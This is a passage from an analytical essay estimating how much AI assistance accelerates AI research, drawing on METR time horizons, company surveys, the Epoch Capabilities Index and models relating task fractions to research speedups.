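| Saved, if *c* is a half | 17% | 12% |

The team in this example saves between 12% and 30% of its hours, which corresponds to a labour speedup of 1.14 to 1.44 under Amdahl's law. Estimating the automated fraction directly from the 50% horizon would give 55%. Counting tasks instead of hours would be far more misleading, because 98% of the tasks are shorter than 16 hours.

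The example also shows that neither 50% nor 80% is a natural threshold for delegating. If checking the result takes a quarter as long as doing the task yourself, delegating saves time on average whenever the chance of success is above 25%. A higher threshold makes sense when checks can miss errors or when errors are expensive, as when a bug spoils a large training run. On the same curve, the horizon for 99% reliability would be about 10 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

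The calculation can also give a trend. If the team gave AI every task regardless of length, AI would complete tasks worth 53% of the hours. Doubling the 50% horizon to 32 hours would raise this to 63%, and two more doublings would raise it to 81%. With a doubling every four months, the share would rise by 28 percentage points in a year. It would rise more slowly at first in a company whose researchers spend most of their time on month-long projects. The distribution of task lengths affects the trend as well as the level. A company could measure this distribution much more easily than it could run a randomized trial.

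### Running an experiment and choosing the next one

METR's suite consists mostly of engineering tasks. Anthropic has a test closer to research, in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude has to come up with improvements, run them, time them and try again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

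As Anthropic cautions, this doesn't mean that AI could make its real training runs 52 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have presumably already worked hard on the code for expensive runs. The test is better evidence about labour, since it suggests that AI can do this kind of optimisation without a person once someone has set the goal and the correctness checks. The comparison with a skilled person covers only one working day. In METR's RE-Bench, an earlier set of seven machine learning problems, AI agents beat experts when both had two hours, but experts given eight hours did better than the best agents. Current agents are much better, but people may still gain more from extra time.

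METR (2026) gives further reasons for caution in interpreting attempts to speed up the training of small models. The relevant ideas may already be in an AI's training data. Published records show the ideas that worked but not those that failed. What helps a model with 124 million parameters may not matter for one with over 100 billion, although some contributions, such as the Muon optimizer, have been useful at large scale. Training small models is also only one part of AI research, so METR leaves open how much speeding it up would accelerate AI research as a whole.

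Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

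Since the researchers had made a poor choice in every case, winning 64% of the comparisons doesn't show better judgement overall. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20%. If half of a researcher's moves were of each kind, the model's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time. That could still be useful to a researcher who can recognise a good suggestion, but it would be a poor record for an AI working alone, which would have to follow its own suggestions every time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

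Agents have also run whole projects. In one, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents had a score to improve that they could check after each attempt. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic deploys.

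Results have been much worse on tasks without such a number. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to MIT Technology Review, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kirgis and colleagues report similar results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). In two case studies, agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results.

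Rejected projects like these show how a task fraction can mislead. Engineering takes up many of the hours in a research project, so an index weighted by hours could record a large automated share for both projects in Kirgis's study. But if nobody can use the results, they contribute nothing to a progress multiplier.

### Success on real tasks at OpenAI

Inside companies, agents handle real requests rather than tasks written as tests. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those multi-day tasks are the hardest the system can manage, and data in the same report show that it often needed help with shorter ones. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than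 half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

The unaided success rate on these tasks was therefore less than half of the overall success rate. Even the unaided rate may be too high, because OpenAI's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. For example, if agents had succeeded on 50 tasks, failed on 30 and had unclear results on 20, leaving out the unclear ones would raise the success rate from 50% to 63%.

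Naam used OpenAI's later figures and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real work. His estimates are about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's horizons using benchmark scores gives lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so he thinks the gap between real work and METR's horizons is widening.

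OpenAI's published rates suggest that this slow growth depends on the choice of 80%. Fitting the same kind of curve as METR to OpenAI's unaided success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation is very rough, since it uses two points per month and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But it suggests that real tasks may have got easier for AI at nearly the pace of METR's test tasks, while something other than length kept causing failures on short ones. Unclear requests could be part of the cause.

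The gap in level is harder to dismiss, although some of it comes from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the code can be much faster. Naam writes that forecasters expected this difference to account for a factor of up to ten.

A tenfold change in the time horizon can greatly change the task fraction. If the 50% horizon in the illustration were 1.6 hours instead of 16, AI would handle only the half-hour tasks, and the team would save 5% of its hours instead of 30% (with *c* = 0.25).

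Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents had a 35% success rate at launching training runs, less than half their rate at monitoring them. A single time horizon doesn't capture this difference, and neither does any formula that depends only on task length.

Success rates from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is much higher than OpenAI's rate for its longer tasks, and Anthropic's standard isn't obviously laxer, since it counts only successes without corrections. But Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are rather than how long they would take, and it has Claude judge whether each session succeeded.

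### Why passing a test overstates usable work

Test designers do part of the work for the AI by specifying exactly what they want. A task in METR's suite asks for code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that people took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to write the code. The specification is 3,000 words long. In a company, someone would have to work out the rules in it and write them down, and might discover some only while writing the code. An AI that passes the test saves the time needed to write the code, but not the time needed to write the specification.

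METR's tasks also need little background knowledge. Its human testers get the same instructions as the AI and have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who has worked on the code for years needs less time and knows what the instructions leave out. In METR's first randomized trial, AI slowed down developers who were working on code they knew well. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced engineer does in eight hours.

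Automatic scoring is probably the biggest problem. A program can check whether code gives the right output, but not whether another engineer could maintain it or whether it solves the right problem. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests, and that they also do worse on messier tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites other differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. The tasks don't involve working with other agents, they rarely penalise mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. The last difference is especially relevant to AI research, where chips are scarce. An agent that finds a good setting by running 200 experiments might pass a test but use too much compute to be practical.

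These differences reduce the time saved because they lower the true chance of success and make checking take longer, since a person has to look for faults that an automatic test would miss. OpenAI's researchers described some of their agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review before they scale it up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). In the illustration, the chance of success on eight-hour tasks is 67%. If half of those successes were unusable and checking took a third of the task time, giving AI these tasks would save no time.

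### Where tests may understate AI's contribution

METR's way of measuring how long tasks take humans may make AI look less capable than it is. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people failed counts as short if one person solved it quickly. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%, which is a small correction compared with the gap between test tasks and real ones.

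Test results can also lag behind the AI that companies use. METR doesn't measure every model, and it limits the time and text its agents can use. Companies can spend much more. OpenAI says the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers each used at least $23,000 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Companies could use some of that AI for repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 88%. The GPT-5 results suggest a smaller gain, because repeating a task doesn't help if the model fails it every time. Someone also has to identify the attempt that worked.

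The largest understatement probably comes from scoring AI without human help. If an agent does seven hours of an eight-hour task and then needs a hint, a test of unaided work counts the attempt as a failure, though the agent may have saved someone most of a day. Many of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded with human intervention could be like this. The time saved depends on whether the intervention was a one-line reply or an hour of debugging, which OpenAI could check by recording how long each intervention took.

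OpenAI's researchers seem to value this kind of help highly. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer who had a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is worth as much as a full team without them, the agents are worth a 1.67-fold increase in headcount. These are opinions, with the usual problems of surveys, but it's hard to see why researchers would give such answers if agents were useful only for tasks that they could finish without human help.

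AI may also contribute to research by suggesting ideas, and tests of finished tasks don't measure that contribution. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. A task index would probably put that conversation at one of its lower levels because a person led the work, even if the idea would have failed without the suggestion.

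## The measured pace of AI progress

The evidence so far covers inputs to AI research, such as people's time, code and completed tasks. A progress multiplier describes the output, so another approach is to look for it in how fast models improve. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, models should gain in one year what they used to gain in two. Researchers can measure the gain reasonably well. It is much harder to tell what caused a change in pace, because progress also sped up sharply in 2024, when AI probably helped too little to be the cause.

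### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor gauge of pace, because its score stops rising once models solve nearly everything in it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining more than fifty benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that each model *m* has one overall capability *C*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

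$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

Epoch's index has no natural unit. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. Dividing the points gained per year in one period by the points gained per year in another gives a multiplier.

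The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from non-reasoning models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

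This public index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by roughly 14 to 16 points a year. The exact rate depends on the end date. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was about 15 points a year, but from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks before Fable 5, it was 16.5.

Some other measures also show the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

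Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth showed no acceleration. It uses a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

AI assistance probably did not cause the 2024 acceleration. In late 2024, the four researchers surveyed by the AI 2027 forecasters estimated that AI sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 1.15, and even that was probably too high. The index's pace can therefore nearly double for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing research.

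### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company tests for "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress". A single strong model is not enough, because the doubling has to be sustained. Gains from other causes do not count, and faster coding counts only if it makes models improve faster. Kwa adds that growth in compute does not count towards the doubling.

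In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "well short" of this threshold and that AI had mostly accelerated engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa's higher figure is compatible with this because it is for researchers alone. However, he could not assess how Anthropic had reached its conclusion because the company had not published its method. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out a similar problem with Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on internal monitoring that the public could not see to look for signs of acceleration.

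Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic combines its results with Epoch's public data, but the two sets overlap little. Scores on Anthropic's scale are therefore hard to compare with scores on Epoch's. A change of slope within Anthropic's own series is easier to interpret, provided its benchmarks don't favour newer models.

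In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling, but its estimate of the speedup was by then at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI developing its own successors). In the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, the estimate was about 1.7. Because these estimates are so close to 2, the choice of which models and causes to include in the calculation matters a great deal.

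### METR's estimate from inside the company

METR reached a higher estimate in its November 2026 report on Anthropic. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

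Much of the difference from Anthropic's published figures comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October 2026. thezvi notes that, based on the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Speedup |
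|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 card | Anthropic's index, before METR's newest data | About 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models | Anthropic's index, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models added | The same index | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | Pace on well-specified tasks, all causes | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| AI Futures Project | The part of METR's doubling due to AI | About 1.7 |

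Adding other companies' models lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR gives two possible reasons. If Anthropic was behind the leading companies in 2025, some of its later progress was catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

Epoch's public scores provide some evidence that Anthropic was catching up. At the end of September 2025, its best model was about 3 points behind GPT-5. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model. Anthropic's best score rose by 15.5 points in between, and closing the gap with GPT-5 accounts for about a fifth of that rise.

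The same scores allow a rough check on METR's ratio. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Fable 5, a ratio of 1.7. No Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 on the index by mid-August 2026, and extending the second period by two months to that date lowers the ratio to 1.4, which removes nearly half of the apparent acceleration.

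METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of about 1.7 for AI alone. Under a strict reading of "AI-attributable", this falls short of a doubling. If AI is responsible for 80% of the speedup, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.4 times its old level for AI's share to be a doubling, which is within METR's range but above its central estimate. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks, based on the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed the threshold. Her view is easier to defend if the policy doesn't require subtracting the contribution of other causes.

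METR also collected staff estimates from informal polls. Employees with the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into them. Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold productivity gain would imply a research speedup of 1.3 to 3.9 times, given labour exponents between 0.1 and 0.55.

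METR's team disagreed on some points, according to an Associated Press story carried by NewsBreak (2026). The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Three months before the report, even the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had given such a fast pace less than a 4% chance. Forecasters can be wrong, but their surprise is a reason to closely examine other explanations for the steeper slope.

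### The attribution problem

Companies steadily increase their compute, staff and data, so models would improve even without AI assistance. The earlier pace of progress already includes the effect of this steady growth. If progress has accelerated, at least one of these inputs must have started growing faster, or companies must have begun using them better.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, was not the cause, but other explanations remain possible. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, suggests that progress also sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute. That speedup may have been a one-off gain from expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. A company can get such a gain by moving compute from one kind of training to another, even if its total compute keeps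 growing at the same rate. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions.

A single large training run could produce a similar pattern. Three writers at the publication Scheme point out that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If one bigger run caused the jump, they think the real speedup could be only 1.2x to 1.5x. An unusually large run can raise a company's scores without changing its long-run growth in compute, so later models would show whether the steeper slope continues.

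Attribution is harder still because a model reflects research done many months before its release, so AI assistance affects the index only after a delay. Anthropic's slope changed around October 2025, so much of the research behind the first models after the change was done when coding agents were considerably weaker. METR therefore thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Fitting one straight line to the whole year averages over that shift.

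METR could not compare Anthropic's pace in 2026 with the pace it would have had without AI, so it used the company's past pace as the baseline. METR acknowledges that this past period may have been unusually slow. Even a normal past pace would be the wrong baseline if research gets harder over time. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI speeds up research, but that growing complexity, limited resources and the difficulty of directing many agents will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. If he is right, AI could be contributing substantially even if progress holds steady at 15 points a year, because progress without it would have slowed.

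A moderate contribution could also be too small to see. Suppose models gain 15 points a year, half from better algorithms and half from more compute. If AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, algorithms add 11.25 points instead of 7.5. Compute still adds 7.5, so the total becomes 18.75 points and overall progress is only 1.25 times as fast.

A short series may not reveal that change. For a record-setting model released in early September 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction interval reaches about 5.5 points above its trend line. If models gained an extra 3.75 points a year, they would take about 18 months to get that far above the trend, and longer in practice because the interval widens with time. Fitting a line through many models could reveal the change somewhat sooner. If the rate rose from 15 to 29 points a year, models would exceed the interval within about five months.

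Under the same assumptions, algorithms would have to supply 22.5 points a year instead of 7.5 to double the overall pace, so AI would have to make algorithmic progress three times as fast. If AI has raised the overall pace by a factor of 1.7, as the AI Futures Project infers, the factor for algorithms is 2.4. A takeoff model that needs a multiplier for algorithmic progress, like Kokotajlo and Lifland's, should therefore not use the ratio of index slopes directly.

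### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency would be a more direct measure because it leaves out the effect of using more compute. It is usually expressed as the factor by which the training compute needed to reach the same performance falls each year. If this factor rose after AI began to help, the change would be much closer to a multiplier for algorithmic progress, although more staff or more experiments could also have contributed.

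Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency vary far too much to calibrate a speedup multiplier. One estimate is about 3x a year. Another is 6x, with a range from 1x to 50x. Since these gains compound, making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast would raise 3x a year to 5.2x, and doubling its speed would raise it to 9x. Both are well inside the 1x to 50x range, which allows anything from no algorithmic progress to progress about 3.6 times as fast as the 3x estimate.

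Estimates of catch-up progress are higher still, at 16x to 60x a year. They measure how quickly later models can match what a leading model has already done, which is easier than reaching that level first because developers can, for example, train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. On the compounding scale, 16x to 60x is about 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as 3x a year. Comparing an older estimate for leading models with a newer one for catch-up would therefore show a large acceleration that came entirely from the change of definition.

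AI companies can measure the pace of progress better than outsiders because they know how much compute each run used and which changes they tested. According to thezvi, METR had access to Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as data on headcount and how progress was divided among individual staff. These records are well suited to separating AI's contribution from other causes, but Anthropic redacted some of the material, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR acknowledges.

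### Has the pace risen?

Naam thinks that the rate of progress has not risen, and the public index supported this view up to September 2026. The best score had followed nearly the same trend line for two years, while the amount of code merged by Anthropic's engineers grew from slightly above its earlier level to eight times that level. If AI were strongly accelerating research across the industry, we would expect the score to have started rising faster.

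Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI is already speeding up AI development. Anthropic supports this claim with its staff poll, the growth in its code output, and the time horizon, which it says used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. The poll and code output show that people produce more, while the time horizon has the same attribution problem as the index. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR's report, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

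The two views conflict less than they seem to. A steady public trend is evidence against a large acceleration across the industry, but not against a multiplier of 1.25 or a recent acceleration in unreleased models. METR's evidence is about one company and depends heavily on unreleased models.

Newer public scores are less favourable to Naam. Globaia gives the best score in November 2026 as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. That is at the top of the 90% interval from Epoch's earlier trend line, which predicted 168 for that month. But the two scores may not be comparable, because Epoch moved the index to a new statistical model on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 122 in Globaia's chart but scored 126 in Epoch's September data. A fair test would refit the old trend with the new method and then check whether Fable 5.2 lies above it.

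## Converting one input into the other

A takeoff model that takes a task fraction as input cannot directly use a measured speedup, and one that takes a multiplier cannot directly use a rating such as the 26% of research work that Claude leads at Anthropic. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Different plausible elasticities turn the same task fraction into quite different speedups, and the differences grow as AI automates more tasks.

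### Fully automated tasks

Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the hours that researchers worked before AI. It does this work without using any human time, and it doesn't help with the rest. If the elasticity of substitution ε is below 1, researcher uplift is

$$U=(1-f)^{-1/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Kwa's general equation for uplift reduces to this when the speedup on the automated tasks has no limit. The automated tasks then drop out, and only the work that people still do holds back output. Solving for *f* gives the task fraction that a known uplift implies:

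$$f=1-U^{-(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift if *f* is 26% | Uplift if *f* is 50% | Uplift if *f* is 90% | *f* implied by an uplift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 1.57 | 2.83 | 32 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 4 | 100 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 3.33 | 16 | 10,000 | 16% |

With 26% of the work automated, researchers get 35% more done if the elasticity is zero and 83% more if it is 0.5. In reverse, an uplift of 2 implies that AI has automated 50% of the work if the elasticity is zero and 29% if it is 0.5.

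Raising the elasticity from 0 to 0.5 squares the uplift, so the choice of elasticity matters more as the uplift grows. At 90% automation, the uplift is 10 with an elasticity of 0 and 100 with an elasticity of 0.5. Even if today's automated fraction were measured perfectly, a model's results for later years could still depend mostly on the elasticity.

Modellers choose different elasticities. METR's simple model assumes an elasticity of zero. METR gives the equivalent parameter in the AI Futures Project's model as −2, which corresponds to an elasticity of one third. Kwa's simplest estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, 2.83, would imply a task fraction of 65% with METR's value and 50% with the AI Futures Project's.

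Converting researcher uplift into the pace of research adds a second unknown, the labour exponent. With exponents between 0.1 and 0.55 and elasticities between 0 and 0.5, a task fraction of 26% makes research between 1.03 and 1.39 times as fast. The reverse calculation is less precise. Over the same ranges, an AI speedup of exactly 1.5 times would be consistent with a task fraction anywhere from 31% to 98%.

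The formula in METR's simple model gives an uplift equivalent to having more staff, while Kwa's 2.83 describes the same staff working faster. The AI Futures Project converts extra staff to extra speed by taking the square root, so having eight times as many people is worth about as much as everyone working 2.83 times as fast. By that rule, Kwa's estimate implies a task fraction of 88% at zero elasticity, not 65%.

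### AI work that still takes human time

At an elasticity of 1 or above, the formula has no finite answer, because it assumes that AI supplies unlimited automated work, and more of that work can always make up for a shortage of the rest. For example, at an elasticity of exactly 1 and a task fraction of 26%, each doubling of the automated work raises total output by 20%.

In practice, people have to write instructions and check results, so the speedup is finite. This gives finite answers at every elasticity and makes the choice of elasticity less important:

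| Speedup on the automated 26% | Uplift at elasticity 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 1.31 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.70 | 3.31 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 1.83 | No finite value |

Anthropic's 26% doesn't meet the formula's conditions because it is a share of current work, and that work still needs human supervision. Most of the company's other work is only partly assisted, which the formula can't represent because it assumes each task takes either no time or as long as before.

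It is tempting to add up the time saved on all tasks and use the total as *f*. The earlier illustration gave 34% this way, with AI saving 80% of the time on the 26% of work that it leads, a fifth on another 65% and nothing on the rest. At an elasticity of 0.5, putting 34% into the formula gives an uplift of 2.3. The correct method gives each group of tasks its own share of hours *sᵢ* and its own speedup *gᵢ*:

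$$U=\left(\sum_i s_i\,g_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\right)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

This gives only 1.61. The formula for full automation overstates the gain because it assumes a third of the work no longer takes any human time, so researchers can get as much of it as they want. In the example, AI has made most of the work slightly faster, and getting more of it done still takes human hours. At zero elasticity, both methods give 1.51, because extra output from the faster tasks is then worthless.

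### What modellers start from

Because the conversion is so uncertain, it matters which quantity a modeller measures. Thomas Kwa built METR's simple model partly because he was dissatisfied with time horizons. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, and Kwa found that changing it could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range of dates much more.

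The AI Futures Project uses horizons, coding uplift and revenue together. One of its forecasters replied to Kwa that there was very little evidence about current uplift, its trend, or how it relates to the automated fraction. The forecaster was more open to the idea that uplift is as good a guide as the horizon, or slightly better, and thought better data in a year or two could strengthen Kwa's case.

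Kwa's argument relies on the change in uplift over time. He assumed an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026, which means a task fraction of 37.5% at zero elasticity, and a fraction of at most 20% a year earlier. The ratio of automated to remaining work then rose from at most 0.25 to 0.6, a factor of at least 2.4 in a year. He argued that a rise this steep counts against the slowest forecasts, because in the slow version of the AI Futures Project's model, AI would automate 95% of AI research at a horizon of 14 years, well short of the 125 years the project had assumed for its automated coder.

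The elasticity has little effect on this trend. If it is one third instead of zero, the same uplifts imply much lower fractions, 14% and 27%, but the ratio of automated to remaining work still rises by a factor of 2.3. The conversion may therefore preserve a trend in uplift even when the resulting level is unreliable.

But the trend is sensitive to errors in the readings. The 1.6 was the AI Futures Project's published median, which the project corrected to 1.8 during the exchange. If the ratio kept growing at the same yearly rate, that correction would bring 95% automation forward from about four years away to under three. The earlier reading matters even more. If AI had automated only 5% of the work at the start of 2025, which is plausible given METR's first randomized trial, the ratio rose 11-fold in the year. Kwa meant his 20% as an upper limit, so his calculation gives only a minimum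 for the slope.

Kwa still suggests using the horizon to estimate how quickly automation rises as software improves, by combining it with a guess at how research divides into tasks of different lengths and perhaps correcting for the gap between tests and real work. He also suggests repeating uplift studies, giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, and counting how many things AI takes over each year.

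Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticizes forecasters more broadly for extending whatever trend is easiest to measure. Some extend the growth of training compute and then have to guess how much compute would match the best researchers. Others extend the time horizon, though its test tasks leave out much of what researchers do. A test task might involve fine-tuning a small model, while a researcher might run five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear standard of success.

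Epoch would rather track research task by task, alongside the existing measures. Its task list would also help with the conversion if someone added how many hours each task took before AI and how much faster it is now. Those figures would supply the shares and speedups in the formula for several groups of tasks, leaving the elasticity as the only unknown.

### A calibration without a task fraction

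Cunningham and colleagues avoid the task fraction by asking how much each gain in capability adds to research. Their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration comes from three numbers, whose product has to be greater than 1:

- **Return to research:** how much faster algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so the result is 1.
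- **Effect of algorithms on capability:** about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. They infer this from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect.
- **Effect of capability on research effort:** how much one more index point adds to research effort, which is nearly unknown.

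The last number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, compared with the 9% implied by Anthropic's staff survey.

METR's note on the paper describes the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft. The threshold depends heavily on the growth rates assumed. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. If research effort were growing tenfold a year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be about 32%. Faster growth in effort is plausible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept the slower figure partly because that share was probably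 still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

The effect of capability on research is the most uncertain of the three because nobody understands well how AI's abilities translate into useful research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from company budgets. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes at the margin. The effect of one index point is then the share of research spending spent on running AI, multiplied by a factor for the extent to which more capable AI can substitute for a larger amount of AI. Earlier work implies that this factor is between 0.15 and 0.3.

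No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to running AI, but the share needed to reach the 15% threshold can be calculated. It is just over half at the top of the range, while at the bottom even the whole budget would fall slightly short. This method needs neither a task fraction nor an uplift survey, but it assumes that managers already know what AI is worth to them.

Cunningham and colleagues also list data that companies could release:

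- the training compute of models since 2024, so that outsiders can estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency;
- numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority;
- spending on experiments and on running AI for research, by field and over time;
- total research spending, with an index of how the prices of staff and compute have changed;
- AI's performance on real training problems, and the returns to spending on AI, people or both;
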